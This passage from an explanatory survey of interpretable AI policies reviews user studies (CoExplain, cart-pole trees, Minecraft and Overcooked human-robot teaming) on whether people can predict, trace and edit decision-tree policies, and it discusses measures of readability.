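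Chen and colleagues split each data set in two so that the participants' knowledge would conflict with the network's. They derived the participants' guideline from one part and trained the original network on the other. They split the income and heart data by sex and the house data by whether the building was more than 50 years old. The guideline therefore resembles textbook knowledge that only partly fits the cases the network was trained on.

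For each case, participants predicted the model's answer, first without seeing the tree and then with it in view:

| Correct predictions of the model's answer | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tree hidden | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income, tree visible | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices, tree hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices, tree visible | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
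| Heart disease, tree hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease, tree visible | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Both editing groups did significantly better than the Read-only group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the "generation effect", the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The editors predicted models that they had changed to match the guideline they had just learned, while the Read-only group predicted a model that often contradicted it. Editing may have brought the models closer to what the editors expected more than it improved their understanding of a given model. Asking a second group to predict the edited models without having edited them would separate the two effects.

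The assignment to groups may also have been less random than Chen and colleagues describe, because the 14 participants in the preliminary study appear to be the Editable group. The two groups have the same size and participant labels, and Chen and colleagues mention analysing the preliminary study's prediction results with the main ones.

The most surprising result is that Read-only participants predicted the model's answer for house prices only 61.9% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They had a tree of at most four levels in front of them, and following it by hand would have been right about 97% of the time. Some participants may have misread the tree, but others seem to have been unwilling to follow it. One complained that having more bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high". People may be able to follow a policy by hand and still predict what they think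 it should do.

The other measures cover accuracy, closeness to the guideline and effort:

| Measure | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's part of the data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's part of the data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edit operations | n/a | 14.05 | 9.00 |
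| Rounds of editing | n/a | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Minutes spent editing | n/a | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Chen and colleagues describe CoExplain's accuracy as near-optimal, but on the network's part of the data it is nine points below the original network. The stronger argument for CoExplain is that it does reasonably well on both parts. With the two parts weighted equally, its average accuracy is 72.8%, compared with 65.6% for Editable and 64.2% for Read-only. The differences on the guideline's part varied widely between tasks, and the condition had no statistically significant overall effect there.

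CoExplain's trees also differed more from the guideline rule than the hand-edited trees did, yet they scored at least as well on the data that rule was based on. Closeness to a rule's wording is therefore a poor measure of whether a system preserves the rule's purpose.

Chen and colleagues compared editing the rules with labelling examples, the more usual way to correct a network. For heart disease, they used the guideline rule to simulate a person's labels. The retrained network needed 148 labelled patients to match CoExplain, and they estimate that a person would take about 16 minutes to label that many.

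### When a correction lowers accuracy

Many of these edits made the model less accurate on its training data, so a designer has to decide whether to keep a person's edits or fit the data more closely.

The argument for trusting the person over the network is that an accuracy score covers only the cases in the data and only the outcome that the labels record. The original networks scored 78.9% on familiar cases but only about chance on the others, which could not be inferred from the first figure. Participants who overruled the network in favour of the guideline were right about the cases missing from its training data. The same argument supports the gardener when she restores her rule about mould, because the reward never measured mould.

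The data are needed because a rule can make sense and still be wrong. The hand-edited models averaged under 60% on the network's part of the data. People also make factual mistakes that the data could correct. A pharmacy student was at first puzzled that the enhanced heart-disease rules gave little priority to age, but later concluded that age was not a strong factor. Chen and colleagues warn that overconfident people may insist on rules outside their expertise.

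CoExplain leaves the final decision to the user, who can refuse any change, but the interface favours the data. It gives each tree an accuracy score, while the user's reasons for a rule have no number beside them. Participants accepted 89.74% of the suggested edits. One participant's history on the income task shows how the exchange can go:

| Round | Accuracy of the user's tree | Accuracy after enhancement |
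|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 73.8% |

In rounds 2 and 3, the participant accepted the previous suggestion, made further changes that lowered the tree's accuracy, and received another suggestion that more than made up the loss. The participant kept the last suggestion unchanged as the final tree. On house prices, where the enhancements kept removing building age, the same participant decided, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see." The participant may have been learning from the AI or giving in to it, and the accuracy score can't distinguish between the two.

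Neither the data nor the user's correction should always take priority. Showing the user the cases where the two trees differ would help. If the data contain many such cases and the labels record what matters, the model should normally follow the data. If the data contain few, or the labels leave out something important, it should keep the user's correction even though this lowers the score. So the gardener should keep her mould rule, but she should give up a belief that vents work best at 25 °C if a year of records shows healthier plants at 28 °C.

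### Tracing a policy by hand

Fewer studies have tested people on policies. Silva and Gombolay's wildfire study did not test whether people could read a policy, but an earlier study by Silva and colleagues did. It gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a hard tree, a rule list and a small neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and rated how usable and understandable the policy was. The researchers also recorded their times.

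Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. The network they used was easier to follow than the full one, because Silva and colleagues had reduced its weights to all-or-nothing values and removed its activation functions. Participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it.

Silva and colleagues reported ratings and times but not how many actions the participants got right. A later study, *ReShap* (2026), asked 50 people to infer the actions of a decision tree that plays MsPacman and scored their answers for correctness. It tested only that one tree, so it cannot show that trees are easier to follow than other policies.

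Participants can also trace a rule correctly without understanding it. In a blog post about the study, *Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning (And How to Train Them)*, Silva (2020) concedes that the meaning of "pole angle > −0.41" may not be obvious. If the angle is in radians, as in the standard simulator, the test is always true, because the episode ends before the pole leans that far. A participant could trace this test correctly in all five states without noticing that it never affects the action.

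### Reading a partner's tree while working

Gombolay's group later studied people who work alongside a robot and can see its decision tree. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments. In the first, 48 people watched a simulated robot help build a house in Minecraft. Participants saw no explanation, a short text giving the robot's current decision, or the robot's tree with the active branch highlighted. The researchers paused the game every two minutes to ask questions.

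Both explanations helped people understand how the robot was deciding. Only the tree significantly improved their ability to predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot against the clock. The researchers divided them by how fast they had built it alone:

| Group | Short text | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 13 slower builders | Faster than with no explanation | No benefit, and slower than with the text |
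| 17 faster builders | Slower with explanations overall | Slower with explanations overall |

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the faster builders already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it only took up time. Each tree had only four leaves, but the robot used two trees at once, and one of them changed as the building progressed. Among the faster builders, those who saw both trees took longer than those who saw one.

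Participants still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. Ratings like those in the cart-pole study therefore cannot replace measuring what people do with the tree.

### Editing a partner's tree

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change the tree as well. Fifty participants played Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soup together. They played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One had a barrier that forced the partners to pass items to each other, while the other let them work separately but rewarded them more for combining ingredients.

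Each participant had one of five kinds of partner, with ten people per kind:

- a tree that the participant could edit between rounds
- a tree that retrained itself between rounds, which the participant could view
- a fixed tree that the participant could view
- the same fixed tree, hidden
- a fixed neural network, hidden

The trees tested named conditions, such as what each player was holding, and chose whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, using the probabilities stored at each leaf. The tree was the policy, so a participant's edit changed the partner's behaviour directly, with no network to parse or retrain.

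In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited the tree achieved significantly higher best scores than those who only viewed it. In the other kitchen, the two groups did not differ significantly. In both kitchens, people who only viewed the tree did no measurably better than people who could not see it.

The neural network was the best partner overall, though in the optional kitchen its lead over the editable tree was not significant. The network had started well ahead, averaging 295 points in that kitchen during training, compared with 171 for the tree. Editing made up much of the difference, but even the best teams scored well below the 408 points that two simple hand-written cooperative programs earned together.

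The benefit of editing may depend on how poor the starting tree was. Training began with 256 leaves, but removing unreachable and redundant branches left only two in one kitchen and three in the other. Participants could expand these trees to 16 leaves. A three-leaf tree has plenty of room for improvement, and the same people might have found nothing to add to a good tree with 50 leaves. The study shows that people can extend a very small policy, but it doesn't show whether they can find and repair a fault in a larger one.

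Participants also varied widely. In the optional kitchen, those more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds. On average, participants rated the editor's usability 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28. In the kitchen with the barrier, average scores fell after the first edits and then rose, and several people who edited eventually beat the best team with the neural network. The rest may have needed more than four rounds.

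Without an accuracy score like CoExplain's, the editors had to play another round to see whether a change had worked, and the result also depended on their own play. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes this problem as neglected, since most research is on how agents learn from people's feedback and little is on how people can tell whether the feedback helped. Paleja and colleagues propose simulating the edited partner before the next round and checking its rules for inconsistencies.

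A program can also do some of the editing. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a program examined an Overcooked partner's tree and found a branch that made it pick up dishes too early. After the program's revisions, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. A person could inspect those changes, but nobody tested whether a person would have found the fault.

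### Measuring readability without people

User studies like these are expensive, and each covers only a few policies. Kohler and colleagues (2025) instead used the running time and size of each policy's program as proxies for the two kinds of effort that Lipton distinguished.

The measurements are meaningful only if all the programs are written the same way. Software normally computes a weighted sum in one optimised operation, which takes about as long for 400 weights as for 40. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out. Before unfolding, policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost the same readability scores.

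The evidence that these measures reflect how easily people can read the programs is indirect, because Kohler and colleagues did not time anyone reading them. They point out that the ranking by running time agrees with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than networks, and that the different ranking by size fits Lipton's argument about compact networks.

Running time also probably understates how much harder weighted sums are for people to follow, because a processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, while a person takes far longer to multiply them. Size in bytes can even shrink as a program becomes harder to read. Renaming the gardener's variable from "temperature" to "x" makes the program smaller, and so more readable by this measure, but removes the word most useful to the reader.

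Both measures also give a policy the same score for every reader, so they cannot reflect a reader's skill or beliefs. In Minecraft, the effect of an explanation depended on how well people already played. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who could see a short tree often failed to predict its answers when the answers clashed with their beliefs about houses.

Running time and size are still useful for ruling out policies, since nobody will trace thousands of multiplications by hand. They are less useful for choosing between two short programs, and they do not measure editability. The maize program that Kohler and colleagues copied from an expert is short and quick to run, but a farmer who changes the first dose of fertiliser in it also changes the date of the second.
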